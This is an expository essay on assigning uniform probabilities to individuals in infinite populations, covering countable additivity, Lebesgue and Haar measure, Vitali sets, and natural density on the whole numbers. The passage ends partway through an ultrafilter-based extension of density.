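# Countable additivity and uniform probability over infinite sets: assigning probabilities to individuals in infinite populations

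## The question and the probability theory it needs

A uniform probability distribution over finitely many outcomes gives each one the same probability, which is 1 divided by the number of outcomes. Each face of a fair die has probability 1/6, and each person in a fair draw among a million has one chance in a million. This rule has no obvious counterpart when there are infinitely many outcomes. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued since at least the 1930s about whether and how to extend it. Cosmologists now face the problem too, because some of their theories describe a universe with infinitely many people.

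Suppose an endless corridor has rooms numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with one person in each. The rooms are identical inside, and the occupants cannot see the numbers on the outside of their doors. You are one of these people and you know all of this. What probability should you give to being in room 7? In standard probability theory, you cannot give every room the same probability, even though nothing you know favours one room over another.

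### Not knowing who one is

A lottery usually involves a device. John Norton, in the University of Pittsburgh's *Paradox* course, describes a traditional lottery machine as one that selects among a finite number of outcomes with equal chance, using paper tickets in a container or numbered balls in a barrel. The corridor has no such machine, and nobody shuffled the occupants, who may each have lived in the same room since birth. The only thing you don't know is which occupant you are.

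That ignorance can remain however much you learn about the corridor. Suppose every occupant receives a complete register describing the person in each room. You still cannot find your own entry if nothing you can see or remember distinguishes you from the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) collects several smaller examples of the same predicament. In one, by John Perry, an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in a library. He reads his own biography and a detailed account of the building, and still does not know who or where he is. In another, by David Lewis, two gods know every fact about their world. One throws manna from the tallest mountain and the other throws thunderbolts from the coldest, but neither knows which he is.

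Assigning probabilities to such matters requires possibilities more specific than whole worlds. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, use the term *center* for a person at a time in a possible world. A self-locating probability is the rational probability, given your evidence, that you occupy a particular center. "The corridor exists" is a claim about the world, while "I am in room 7" is a claim about which center in that world you occupy. A person occupies many centers over an hour, so it is simplest to consider the corridor at a single moment, with one center in each room.

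The pull towards equal probabilities is known as Center Indifference, the principle that any two centers in the same world get the same probability. A weaker form covers only centers with the same evidence, which is enough for the corridor because all its occupants have the same evidence. Rejecting the principle for the usual reasons doesn't avoid equal probabilities there. Dogramaci and colleagues explore an alternative, Center Bias, which gives less probability to people who are massively deceived, such as a brain hallucinating a world around it. But Center Bias still gives equal probabilities to two undeceived people in the same world, and the corridor's occupants need not be deceived about anything.

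Because the corridor case involves no machine, one cannot dismiss the problem by replying that no device could pick a whole number with equal chances. But the absence of a machine also removes one reason for assigning equal probabilities. With balls in a barrel, fairness is a fact about the barrel that repeated draws can test. In the corridor, equality rests on a principle about how to reason in ignorance, which someone may reject.

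### Countable and uncountable sets

A set is countably infinite if its members can be listed as first, second, third and so on, so that every member appears after finitely many steps. The rooms are the simplest case, since their numbers already list them. Other sets must first be put in a suitable order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity* (2021) lists all the integers as 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on. It lists the positive fractions in order of the sum of numerator and denominator, as 1, 1/2, 2, 1/3, 3, 1/4, 2/3, 3/2, 4 and so on. Only finitely many fractions share any one sum, so the list reaches every fraction after finitely many steps.

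Sets of this kind can gain members without becoming larger. Hilbert's Hotel, a standard illustration, has the same layout as the corridor, with a guest in every room. When a new guest arrives, the manager moves the guest in room n to room n + 1, for every n, which frees room 1. If infinitely many arrive, the manager moves the guest in room n to room 2n, which frees all the odd-numbered rooms. Putting more people in each room doesn't make the set larger either. In *Two New Infinite Paradoxes*, the blogger Matthew Adelstein imagines a hotel where a coin toss decides whether each room number gets one person or a billion. One can list the population with a billion people per number by taking the billion at number 1 first, then the billion at number 2, and so on, so the two possible populations match one to one.

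The points of an interval, by contrast, cannot all be put in a list, as Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows. Given any list of numbers between 0 and 1, written as decimals, we can construct a new decimal whose nth digit is 4 if the nth number on the list has a 5 in its nth decimal place, and 5 otherwise. The new number lies between 0 and 1 but differs from the nth number in the nth digit, so it is not on the list. The interval is therefore uncountable.

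### Events, axioms and measures

Probability theory starts from a set of outcomes. In the corridor these are "I am in room 1", "I am in room 2" and so on. An event is a set of outcomes, so "I am in an even-numbered room" is the event consisting of rooms 2, 4, 6 and the rest. Kolmogorov (1950), in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, the English edition of a German monograph of 1933, set down five axioms that suffice when the outcomes are finite in number:

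1. The events form a field, meaning that joining two events, taking their overlap, or removing one from the other gives another event.
2. The set of all outcomes is an event.
3. Every event has a probability, which is a real number and not negative.
4. The set of all outcomes has probability 1.
5. If two events have no outcome in common, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

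The fifth axiom is finite additivity. Applying it repeatedly lets us add the probabilities of any finite number of non-overlapping events, but not of infinitely many.

Kolmogorov could motivate these rules from experience. If an experiment is repeated n times and two incompatible events occur m₁ and m₂ times, then one or the other occurs m₁ + m₂ times. The frequency of this combined event is (m₁ + m₂)/n, which is the sum of the two separate frequencies, as the fifth axiom requires.

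For infinite sets of outcomes he added a sixth axiom, the axiom of continuity. It says that if each event in a sequence lies inside the one before, and no outcome belongs to all of them, their probabilities must approach zero. "My room number is above 10", "above 100", "above 1,000" and so on form such a sequence, because every room number is eventually excluded. Given the first five axioms, the sixth is equivalent to countable additivity, the rule that probabilities also add over countably many non-overlapping events.

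One direction of the equivalence takes a few lines. Let A be the union of the non-overlapping events A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and let Rₙ be whatever remains of A after one removes the first n of them. Finite additivity gives

P(A) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ) + P(Rₙ).

The remainders shrink as n grows, and no outcome belongs to all of them, so by the sixth axiom P(Rₙ) tends to zero. The sum of the first n probabilities therefore approaches P(A).

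Countable additivity makes probability a branch of measure theory. A measure assigns sizes to sets so that the size of a countable union of non-overlapping sets is the sum of their sizes. A probability is a normalised measure, meaning that its total is 1. Length is a measure, and so is counting, where the size of a set of rooms is the number of rooms in it. The counting measure gives every room the same size, and the only reason it is not a probability is that the corridor's total size is infinite.

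Kolmogorov offered no argument from experience for the sixth axiom. He held that any random process we can observe gives only finitely many events, and that infinite collections of events enter only as idealised models. He thought it almost impossible to explain what the axiom means empirically. "We limit ourselves, arbitrarily, to only those models which satisfy Axiom VI," he wrote, because researchers of many kinds had found the limitation expedient. Later mathematics confirmed its usefulness. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, treats the axiom as indispensable to the theorems that hold "with probability one". The best known of these is the strong law of large numbers, which implies that in an endless run of fair coin tosses the proportion of heads converges to one half with probability one.

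Expedience of this kind is a good reason for a working mathematician to assume countable additivity. It is a weaker reason for someone in the corridor, because Kolmogorov had in mind experiments that can be repeated any number of times, and nobody can repeat the experiment of being one of the occupants. Whether rational belief has to obey countable additivity is a separate question.

### Why equal probabilities cannot add up to 1

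Writers usually discuss the problem as a draw of one whole number in which every number has the same chance. They call it the infinite fair lottery, or the de Finetti lottery after the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti. Wenmackers (2023), in *Uniform probability in cosmology*, gives the proof that no standard probability can describe this lottery. To apply the proof to the corridor, let p be the probability assigned to each room.

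1. By the third axiom p is a real number and not negative, so it is either positive or zero.
2. Suppose p is positive. Choose a whole number n larger than 1/p. The first n rooms together have probability n × p, which is more than 1. The probability of the whole corridor, which is at least as great, would exceed 1 as well, against the fourth axiom. If p were one in a trillion, a trillion and one rooms would already be too many, and the full sum over all the rooms is infinite.
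3. Suppose p is zero. The corridor is a countable union of single rooms, so by countable additivity its probability is 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0. The fourth axiom requires 1.
4. Both cases are impossible, so no such p exists.

Step 2 of the proof uses only finite additivity and the assumption that p is a real number, since for any positive real number p some whole number exceeds 1/p. Only step 3 needs countable additivity. Someone who wants to keep equal probabilities can therefore either allow probabilities that are not real numbers, so that each person has a positive probability, or give up countable additivity, so that each person has probability zero.

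The continuity axiom gives another way to see step 3. If every room has probability zero, then so does any finite set of rooms, so "my number is above 10" has probability 1. The same holds for "my number is above a million" and for every other finite bound. The axiom requires these probabilities to fall towards zero as the bound rises, but they all equal 1.

Kolmogorov points out that an event of probability zero need not be impossible, and the uniform distribution on an interval gives every point probability zero without contradiction. Kerkvliet and Meester (2014), in *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers*, trace the difference between the interval and the whole numbers to how many zeros one may add. If every point has probability zero, countable additivity gives every countable set probability zero. This is harmless when the whole space is uncountable, but the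 set of all whole numbers is countable, so it would have probability zero instead of one.

The same problem arises if the corridor was not certain to exist. In the framework that Dogramaci and colleagues use, every center has a prior probability, and the probability of a world is the sum of the probabilities of its centers. Suppose the corridor is one of several possible worlds and has probability 1/2. Equal shares for its occupants must then add up to 1/2, but they still add up to zero or infinity. Shares of zero would give the corridor probability zero, however good the evidence for it. Dogramaci and colleagues set infinite populations aside in their paper. They concede that this is an extreme idealisation, since even a finite number of people plausibly pass through infinitely many moments.

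*The Doomsday Argument, Consciousness and Many Worlds* (2002) derives a similar clash for a single person. An observer lives through a countably infinite number of conscious moments and knows nothing that would single one out, so any labels for them are arbitrary. Identifying one of N equally likely moments takes about log₂ N answers to yes-or-no questions, so identifying one of infinitely many takes an infinite string of answers. But the infinite strings are uncountable, by the same diagonal argument as before, so there are more strings than moments, although equal likelihood seemed to require exactly one string for each moment.

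This argument is less secure than the proof from the axioms, because it assumes that every string must pick out some moment. But it does show that finite strings are enough only if the moments can have different probabilities. For example, "yes" could stand for the first moment, "no, yes" for the second, and "no, no, yes" for the third. If each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, the nth moment has probability 1/2ⁿ, and these probabilities add up to 1.

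### Five demands, and what one can give up

Behind the corridor problem lie five demands, each of them reasonable on its own:

- equal probabilities, so that no room is likelier than another;
- countable additivity;
- real-number values for all probabilities;
- a total of 1;
- indifference to numbering, so that handing out the room numbers differently changes no probability.

A fair lottery with 90 tickets meets all five demands. Any set of k tickets has probability k/90, however the organisers number them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God’s Lottery* covers this case and then examines which of the underlying intuitions can still hold when there are infinitely many tickets. The proof above shows that the first four demands are inconsistent. Wenmackers writes that wanting them all at once is "simply asking too much".

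The fifth demand causes a problem even without countable additivity. We can sort the rooms into four classes by the remainder when the room number is divided by 4. Swapping number plates can turn any class into any other, so indifference to numbering gives each class probability 1/4. The even-numbered rooms make up two of these classes and so have probability 1/2. But we can also rearrange the plates so that the rooms now showing multiples of 4 show all the even numbers and the other rooms show all the odd numbers. Indifference then requires 1/4 to equal 1/2. This argument uses no infinite sum, but it does assume that collections such as the even-numbered rooms have probabilities. Someone could save indifference by denying that.

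People have responded in five main ways. The first, de Finetti's, is to give each person probability zero and keep only finite additivity. The second is to give each person an infinitesimal probability, which is positive but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n, and so is not a real number. The third is to keep all the standard axioms and use unequal weights, for example 1/2 for room 1, 1/4 for room 2 and 1/8 for room 3. The fourth is to give everyone the same weight, accept that the total is infinite, and use the weights only for comparisons, which Adelstein calls relative probability in *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption*. The fifth is to assign no probabilities here at all. *Against Self-Location* (2024) lends support to this response by arguing that indifference is not an a priori rule for beliefs about who one is.

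## Uniform probability on intervals and other sets of finite measure

The interval from 0 to 1 has infinitely many points, yet standard probability theory gives it a uniform distribution. In a 2026 online debate about whether one's own existence is evidence for an infinite population, one participant explained the contrast with cases like the corridor by saying that a uniform distribution makes sense only relative to some measure, and that this measure must give the whole set a finite size. Both conditions are nearly right, but each needs a correction that matters for populations of people.

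### Length as probability

The construction divides one length by another. If S is a set of real numbers with length λ(S), the uniform distribution on S gives any part A the probability

P(A) = λ(A) / λ(S).

Under a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 2, the subinterval from 0.5 to 1 has probability 0.5/2, or 1/4. The same calculation works for area. Norton's example in *The Material Theory of Induction* is a dartboard of 144 square inches, on which each square inch has probability 1/144. *General Uniform Distributions*, part of the online probability text Random, states the rule for any measure λ: a subset A of S has probability λ(A)/λ(S), provided that λ(S) is finite and greater than zero. When λ counts the members of a finite set, each of n outcomes has probability 1/n.

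The length in the formula is Lebesgue measure, which the French mathematician Henri Lebesgue constructed around 1900. It gives the interval from a to b the length b − a and extends this to far more complicated sets. Ciesielski (1989), in *How Good Is Lebesgue Measure*, sets out its main properties, which on the line come to these:

- The sets that have a length, called measurable sets, include the complement of each of their number and the union of any countable collection of them.
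- The interval from 0 to 1 has length 1.
- Length is countably additive.
- Moving a set rigidly along the line does not change its length.

Dividing every length by the same positive number preserves countable additivity, so the result obeys all of Kolmogorov's axioms. If you then learn that the point lies in some part R of positive length, conditioning gives the uniform distribution on R.

### Why every point can have probability zero

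A single point lies inside intervals of length 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on, so its own length must be zero. Countable sets also have length zero. If we list the members of such a set, we can cover the first with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, and so on. Together these intervals have length at most ε, which can be as small as we like. The fractions between 0 and 1 are countable, so under a uniform distribution on that interval their total probability is zero, even though every stretch of the interval contains infinitely many of them.

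In the corridor, giving every room probability zero made the total probability zero. This does not happen with the interval because its points cannot all be listed, so countable additivity does not require their probabilities to add up to the probability of the whole. Norton notes that standard probability theory does not define a sum of uncountably many zeros. The interval instead gets its probability of 1 from its length.

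Assigning positive probabilities to the points would not work either. If the probabilities of individual points sum to 1, at most n points can have probability 1/n or more. Every point with positive probability meets this threshold for some n, so only countably many of the interval's uncountably many points can have positive probability. TsviBT (2016), in *Uncountable sample spaces are way too large*, concludes that one cannot describe a uniform distribution on an interval by assigning a number to each point.

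The set's total measure must be positive as well as finite. Suppose someone tries to define a uniform distribution over the corridor's occupants by moving them to the rational numbers between 0 and 1, one person at each. The population now fits inside an interval of length 1, but the set of points it occupies has length zero, so the probabilities would require dividing by zero.

### Why the whole line fails

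The number of points in a set does not determine whether it has a uniform distribution. The interval between 0 and 1 has one and the real line does not, even though the function ln(x/(1 − x)) pairs their points one to one.

The real line can be divided into countably many unit intervals, such as those from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from −1 to 0, each containing its left end but not its right. Shifting the line by one unit carries each interval onto the next, so a distribution that gives shifted sets the same probability must give every unit interval the same probability. As with the rooms in the corridor, no value works, because zero would make the total probability 0 and any positive value would make it infinite. For this reason Wenmackers calls a uniform distribution on the line just as paradoxical as one on the whole numbers. Replacing each occupant of the corridor with a continuous row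 of people, one for every point of an interval, would not help.

The pairing function carries the uniform distribution on the interval to a probability distribution on the line, but the new distribution doesn't give equal probabilities to stretches of equal length. The stretch from 0 to 1 has a probability of about 0.23, and the stretch from 10 to 11 has a probability of about 0.00003.

Norton finds the same difficulty in the steady-state cosmology that Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle proposed in 1948 and that astronomers later abandoned. In that theory new matter keeps appearing throughout an infinite space, and Bondi and Gold took the probability of its appearing in a region to be proportional to the region's volume. Norton argues that probabilities cannot describe this process, though he accepts that the ordinary analysis works inside any finite volume. This seems too strong,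 because the Poisson process, the standard statistical model for scattering points at a constant average density, gives consistent probabilities for how many atoms appear in each litre even when there are infinitely many litres. It does not give a uniform probability for picking one atom from all of them. Likewise, we can consistently suppose that people are scattered through infinite space at some average density without there being any uniform probability for which of them you are.

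### Shifts, rotations and compact groups

The interval and the line are two cases of a general theorem about groups. A group here is a collection of moves that we can combine and undo, such as the turns of a circle or the shifts of a line. Each point of the circle corresponds to the turn that brings a fixed starting point there, so we can treat the circle itself as a group, and likewise the line and the integers. Roughly, a group is compact if finitely many patches can cover it, however small the patches are. The circle is compact, while the line is only locally compact, which means that each of its points has a compact region around it.

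A Haar measure on such a group is a nonzero measure that is finite on compact subsets and unchanged by shifts. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Haar measure*, every locally compact group has one, it is unique up to a constant factor, and its total is finite if and only if the group is compact. An invariant probability is a Haar measure with total 1, so it exists exactly when the group is compact, and it is then unique.

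A non-compact group fails for a reason close to the argument about unit intervals. Suppose a compact patch has positive size s. Because the group is not compact, any finite collection of shifted copies of the patch leaves room for another that touches none of them. Repeating this step gives a countably infinite collection of non-overlapping copies, each of size s, so the total size is infinite.

On a finite group with n members, the invariant probability gives each member 1/n (LMFDB, *Haar measure*). On the circle, it gives each arc its share of the circumference. On the integers, Haar measure is counting measure, which has an infinite total. No countably infinite group has a countably additive invariant probability, because shifts can carry any member to any other, so all members would need the same probability, and infinitely many equal values can't sum to 1.

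The theorem also shows that a uniform distribution need not start from a measure. On a circle, requiring that rotations leave probabilities unchanged determines the measure. A post on the mathematics blog The n-Category Café, *What is the uniform distribution* (2021), uses only the distances between points. At each scale it selects a maximum-entropy distribution, which statisticians often regard as the canonical choice. Because that distribution depends on the unit of length, the post scales the space up without limit and defines the uniform distribution as the limit of the selected distributions. It then checks the definition against cases where the answer is already known, such as finite sets and spaces with a Haar measure. A uniform distribution therefore needs some structure, which can be symmetries, distances or a measure, and a bare infinite set has none of these.

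### How the answer depends on the measure

*Random* notes that every probability distribution is trivially uniform with respect to itself. In this sense, the corridor has a uniform distribution if we give its rooms the unequal sizes 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but nobody would call that a fair draw. Calling a distribution uniform is informative only when there is some reason for the measure apart from the distribution it produces.

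Even on an interval, a uniform distribution can be hard to justify. Let x be an unknown number between 0 and 1. If x is uniform, then x is at most 1/2 with probability 1/2. But x² is also an unknown number between 0 and 1, and if x² is uniform, then x² is at most 1/4 with probability 1/4. Because x is at most 1/2 exactly when x² is at most 1/4, the two assumptions give the same event different probabilities.

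In general, a new label y has density p(y) = p(x)|dx/dy|, where density is probability per unit of length. A flat density in x stays flat in y only if the relabelling neither stretches nor squeezes the scale anywhere. Norton points out that y = x and y = 1 − x are the only smooth relabellings of the interval that keep the density flat.

Norton argues that we cannot always pick out one label as more natural than another, even though x looks simpler than x². Some relabellings undo themselves, such as y = √(1 − x²). Since x is also √(1 − y²), any reason to prefer x to y is equally a reason to prefer y to x. Yet if x is uniform, the probability that x is at most 1/2 is 0.5, while if y is uniform, it is about 0.13. If all such relabellings had to leave the probabilities unchanged, every proper subinterval would be equally likely. The interval from 0 to 1/2 would then have the same probability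 as each of its halves, so all three would have probability zero.

In Norton's view, background facts settle the choice. A long steel beam with randomly scattered defects, under uniform stress, is equally likely to break in portions of equal length. A dart subject to random disturbances is equally likely to strike regions of equal area. In these cases, the uniform distribution over length or area follows from the physics.

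A relabelling that is not smooth can change a probability not just from 1/2 to 1/4 but from 1 to 0. Consider the numbers between 0 and 1 with no 7 in their decimal expansion. Nine tenths of the interval avoids a 7 in the first place, 81 hundredths avoids it in the first two places, and (9/10)ⁿ avoids it in the first n. These fractions fall to zero as n grows, so the numbers without a 7 have total length zero, and those with a 7 have length 1. But there are as many numbers without a 7 as there are in the whole interval. To see this, write any number in base 9, which uses the digits 0 to 8, then change each 8 to 9 and each 7 to 8, and read the result as an ordinary decimal. Apart from countably many numbers with two expansions, this pairs the whole interval with the numbers that lack a 7. There are just as many numbers with a 7, since they include everything from 0.7 to 0.8. So some one-to-one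 rearrangement of the interval swaps the two sets, sending a set of probability 1 to a set of probability 0.

In the comments on a 2022 blog post by the philosopher Pruss, a reader raised such rearrangements as an objection to the idea that a fair lottery must be unchanged by every relabelling. Pruss replied that a uniform choice of a real number is not really a fair lottery, because the structure of the real numbers affects the result. That seems right, since the distribution gives equal probability to intervals of equal length, which is a weaker condition than fairness between points.

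### Vitali's set

Giuseppe Vitali proved in 1905 that Lebesgue measure does not give every set a length. His proof splits the interval into countably many sets that would all need the same length, like the equally likely tickets in a countable lottery. The proof is easiest to follow on a circle of circumference 1. Put two points in the same family if the distance round the circle from one to the other is a fraction, such as 1/2 or 11/50. Choose one point from each family, and let V be the set of chosen points. For each fraction r, from 0 up to but not including 1, let V(r) be V rotated by a distance r round the circle.

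1. Every point x lies in some V(r). The family of x has a chosen member, and x lies some fraction r further round the circle from it.
2. No point lies in two of these sets. If x were in both V(r) and V(s), it would lie at fractional distances from two different chosen points. Those points would belong to the same family, and V contains only one point from each.
3. The fractions are countable, so there are countably many sets V(r), and together they fill the circle.
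4. Turning the circle changes no probabilities, so all the sets V(r) have the same probability.

No value is possible, for the same reason as with the rooms. Within standard theory, V therefore cannot have a probability. The same holds for any invariant, countably additive measure that gives the whole circle a finite, positive total.

Suppose there is one person at each point of the circle, the sets V(r) are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each person wears a badge with the number of their set. Asking which badge you are wearing is then equivalent to asking which room of the corridor you are in. The original problem therefore also arises in an uncountable population with a uniform distribution, and that distribution assigns no probability to your wearing any particular badge.

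But nobody could hand out the badges, because choosing one point from each of uncountably many families, with no rule to choose by, requires the axiom of choice, which says that such a selection always exists. Ciesielski reports that Robert Solovay proved in 1964 that the axiom is necessary. If the existence of a certain very large infinite number is consistent with set theory, there is a version of mathematics without the full axiom in which every set of real numbers has a length and all the classical theorems of analysis still hold. Every set that ordinary analysis constructs is measurable.

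Philosophers disagree about what probability, if any, to assign to a set like V. Isaacs, Hajek and Hawthorne, in *Non-Measurability, Imprecise Credences, and Imprecise Chances*, recommend an imprecise probability, a range of values rather than a single number, as better than none. Li (2025), in *Are nonmeasurable sets significant for epistemology*, thinks it is rational to have no probability for V, partly because nobody could predict or check whether a spinning pointer had stopped in such a set. Dorr, in *Does non-measurability favour imprecision*, describes an imaginary spinner that God has connected to a lamp, which lights only when the pointer stops at a point God has blessed. If the blessed points formed a Vitali set, anyone could check whether the pointer had landed in it by looking at the lamp. This example does not refute Li's reply to the ordinary case, which concerns devices we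 could build, but that reply does not show that the question about V is meaningless.

Goodsell and Nebel, in *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability*, would rather give up the symmetry. They find it hard to deny that any set, measurable or not, is at least as likely as each of its parts. They also give a proof that weakening countable additivity does not save symmetry in general. It uses Raphael Robinson's 1947 division of the surface of a sphere into four sets, A, B, C and D. Some rotation carries B onto B, C and D together, and another carries C onto A, B and C together. If rotations preserve probability, the first forces C and D to have probability zero and the second does the same for A and B, so the whole sphere has probability zero. The argument needs only finite additivity. On the line and in the plane, however, Stefan Banach proved in 1923 that length and area can be extended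 to every subset while keeping finite additivity and invariance under rigid motions.

### Measuring every subset

Vitali's argument assumes that shifted sets have equal size. Banach and Kuratowski (1929), in *Sur une généralisation du problème de la mesure*, asked whether, without this assumption, a countably additive measure on all subsets of the interval could give every point zero and the whole interval a finite, positive size. They proved that none can if the continuum hypothesis is true. This is the hypothesis that every infinite set of real numbers is either countable or as large as the whole line, and the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it.

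Bartoszyński and Halbeisen (2001), in *On a Theorem of Banach and Kuratowski and K-Lusin Sets*, state the combinatorial result behind the proof. Given the continuum hypothesis, there is an infinite table of subsets of the interval in which each row divides the interval into countably many non-overlapping sets. If one selects finitely many sets from the start of each row, where the number can vary by row, only countably many points lie in a selected set in every row.

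Suppose that a measure of the forbidden kind exists, with total 1. By countable additivity, we can choose finitely many sets from each row so that those from the first row cover all but at most 1/4 of the interval, those from the second all but 1/8, those from the third all but 1/16, and so on. The points missed in at least one row have total measure at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, so the points covered in every row have measure at least 1/2. This is a contradiction, because those points form a countable set, which has measure zero.

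Rejecting the continuum hypothesis is not enough to prove that such a measure exists. Ciesielski describes a 1930 theorem of Stanislaw Ulam showing that if such a measure exists, then so does an infinite number so large that its existence cannot be proved from the usual axioms. Assigning a countably additive probability to every set of people in such a population therefore requires a strong extra axiom, and even then the probability cannot be invariant under shifts.

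### Counting only what is countable

At the other extreme, one assignment uses no structure at all. It gives every countable set probability 0 and every set with a countable complement probability 1, and it leaves all other sets without a probability. Participants in the 2026 debate also considered this assignment.

The rule that assigns probability 0 to countable sets and 1 to sets with countable complements satisfies Kolmogorov's axioms whenever the population is uncountable. A countable union of countable sets is countable, so it also has probability 0, as countable additivity requires. Two sets with countable complements always overlap, because together they leave out only countably many people. A collection of non-overlapping events therefore contains at most one with probability 1, and the total never exceeds 1. On a countable population the rule is inconsistent, because the whole population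 gets 0 as a countable set and 1 as the complement of the empty set.

For an uncountable population, the assignment meets all five demands, including indifference to numbering, which no assignment could do for the corridor. But it gives very few events a probability. For a population as large as the interval, the event "my number is below 1/2" has no probability, and no event has a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

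One cannot fill the gaps and remain indifferent to labels, for the same reason that the even-numbered rooms were a problem in the corridor. Relabelling can turn any set that is as large as the interval, and whose complement is equally large, into any other such set, including either half of itself, so no probability for these sets would be consistent. Pruss states the general result that on an uncountable set every probability invariant under relabelling is either 0 or 1. Norton, who does not require chances to be probabilities, assigns all these intermediate sets a single value, which he reads informally as "as likely as not". A set and each of its halves therefore have the same value, so these values cannot be additive.

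### A person for every point of an interval

Suppose a population has one person for each real number from 0 to 1, and nobody can see their own number. The table gives three ways to answer questions about who you are.

| Question | Uniform in x | Uniform in x² | Countable sets and their complements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am I person 1/3? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is my number a fraction? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is my number below 1/2? | 1/2 | 1/4 | no value |
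| Is its first decimal digit 7? | 0.10 | 0.15 | no value |
| Is it in a given Vitali set? | no value | no value | no value |

All three columns give every individual probability zero, so they all satisfy Center Indifference, and the principle gives no reason to prefer one over another. Asking whether you are more likely to be person 1/3 or person 1/2, given that you are one of the two, doesn't help either, because the usual ratio definition of conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero. Getting 1/2 for "below 1/2" requires a stronger principle, that you are equally likely to be in any two groups whose numbers fill equal lengths, and that principle depends on how people are numbered.

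The probabilities therefore depend on how people are numbered, and the numbering may be arbitrary. Suppose that the people whose numbers contain a 7 have blue eyes and the rest have brown. Under the uniform distribution in x, you have blue eyes with probability 1. If the number plates are redistributed by the swap described earlier, the blue-eyed people hold the numbers without a 7, and the same rule gives you brown eyes with probability 1. The people, their eyes and everything they can observe are unchanged, so ignorance about which person you are cannot justify either conclusion.

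The numbers matter more when they measure something real. One person's moments over an hour are plausibly uncountable, and clock time orders and measures them. If you have lost track of the time, it is natural to give probability 1/4 to being in the first quarter of the hour. But this assumes that equal stretches of clock time deserve equal weight. Someone who thinks a drowsy minute contains less experience than an alert one will prefer a different measure, and the two measures differ in the same way as a distribution uniform in x and one uniform in x².

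Different people are harder to number in this way, because ordinary space cannot hold uncountably many of them. Every human body takes up some volume, so it contains a point whose three coordinates are all fractions. Bodies that do not overlap cannot share such a point, and space has only countably many of these points, even if it is infinite. An uncountable population would have to come from something else, such as uncountably many separate universes, and a collection of universes has no obvious length.

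## Finitely additive uniform probability on the whole numbers

De Finetti's answer to the corridor problem gives up only countable additivity. Every room, and so every finite set of rooms, has probability 0, while the whole corridor has probability 1. No contradiction follows, because finite additivity places no condition on infinite sums.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes, whose objections Wenmackers describes, regarded this as a devious way of holding that infinitely many zeros add up to one. That is not quite fair, because in de Finetti's theory the probability of the whole is not the sum of the probabilities of single outcomes, just as the length of an interval is not the sum of the lengths of its points. But the corridor so far has nothing like length to determine the probabilities of sets of rooms. Giving each room probability 0 does not make the even rooms as likely as the odd ones. Suppose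 someone draws a whole number in a way that gives each number probability 0, then doubles it to pick a room. Each room still has probability 0, but the even rooms together have probability 1.

### Natural density

Number theorists have a standard substitute for length. The natural density of a set A of whole numbers is the limit, as n grows, of the fraction of the first n numbers that belong to A:

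d(A) = lim (members of A among 1, 2, …, n) / n.

This treats the corridor as the limit of longer and longer finite corridors, each of which has an ordinary uniform distribution. Some densities are easy to compute:

- Among the first n rooms, either n/2 or (n − 1)/2 have even numbers. The fraction is never further than 1/(2n) from 1/2, so the even numbers have density 1/2.
- The fraction of multiples of k lies between 1/k − 1/n and 1/k, so their density is 1/k. The same holds for the numbers that leave any other fixed remainder on division by k.
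- At most √n of the first n numbers are squares, a fraction of at most 1/√n. The first million rooms include 1,000 squares, or one in a thousand, and the first trillion include one in a million. The density is 0.

Density is finitely additive, because the counts for two non-overlapping sets add up at every n. Wenmackers (2024) points out in *On the limits of comparing subset sizes within ℕ* that the primes have density 0, although their fraction shrinks only as fast as 1/ln n. Density is therefore a coarse measure, since it gives the primes, the squares and room 7 the same value.

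### Sets without a density

Some simple sets have no density. One example is the set of numbers whose first digit is 1. It contains 1 of the first 9 numbers, 11 of the first 99 and 111 of the first 999, which is exactly 1/9 each time. But every number from 1,000 to 1,999 begins with 1, so the set contains 1,111 of the first 1,999 numbers, or about 0.556. The fraction then falls back to 1/9 by 9,999. It keeps swinging between 1/9 and about 5/9, and each swing takes ten times as many numbers as the one before.

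The running fraction can swing more widely. Wenmackers constructs a set that includes rooms 17 to 256, leaves out rooms 257 to 65,536, includes rooms 65,537 to about 4.3 billion, and continues in the same way. Its running fraction is about 0.95, 0.004 and 0.99998 at the ends of these three stretches.

Kolmogorov's first axiom requires the events to form a field, also known as an algebra. The sets that have a density do not form one, because two sets can each have a density while their overlap has none. Let A be any set of rooms, and pair off the rooms as 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on. Form X by taking from each pair the odd room if it belongs to A and the even room otherwise. Form Y by taking the even room if it belongs to A and the odd room otherwise. X and Y each contain one room from every pair, so both have density 1/2. But the odd rooms in X are exactly the odd rooms in A, and the even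 rooms in Y are exactly the even rooms in A. So if A has no density, then either the overlap of X with the odd rooms or the overlap of Y with the even rooms has none.

If A is the set of numbers beginning with 1, you can therefore give probability 1/2 to being in an odd room and 1/2 to being in X, but density gives no probability for being in both. Kerkvliet and Meester's *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* uses this construction to show that any algebra containing all the sets with a density must contain every set of whole numbers. So you must either leave some overlaps without a probability or find a probability for every set.

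### Extending density to every set

De Finetti wanted probabilities for every set. According to *On the Rudin-Blass Ordering of Measures* (2025), the simplest way to extend density that far uses an ultrafilter, which sorts the sets of whole numbers into large and small ones. The kind needed here obeys four rules:

- no finite set is large;
- of any set and its complement, exactly one is large;
- any set that contains a large set is large;
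- the overlap of two large sets is large.

The running fractions for a set A all lie between 0 and 1. Either the fraction is at most 1/2 for a large set of values of n, or it is above 1/2 for a large set of them. We keep the corresponding half of the interval and repeat the halving, which narrows the interval to a single number, the probability of A. If A has a density, this number equals it, because the running fraction is close to the density for all but finitely many n. The resulting probabilities are finitely additive for the same reason that density is.

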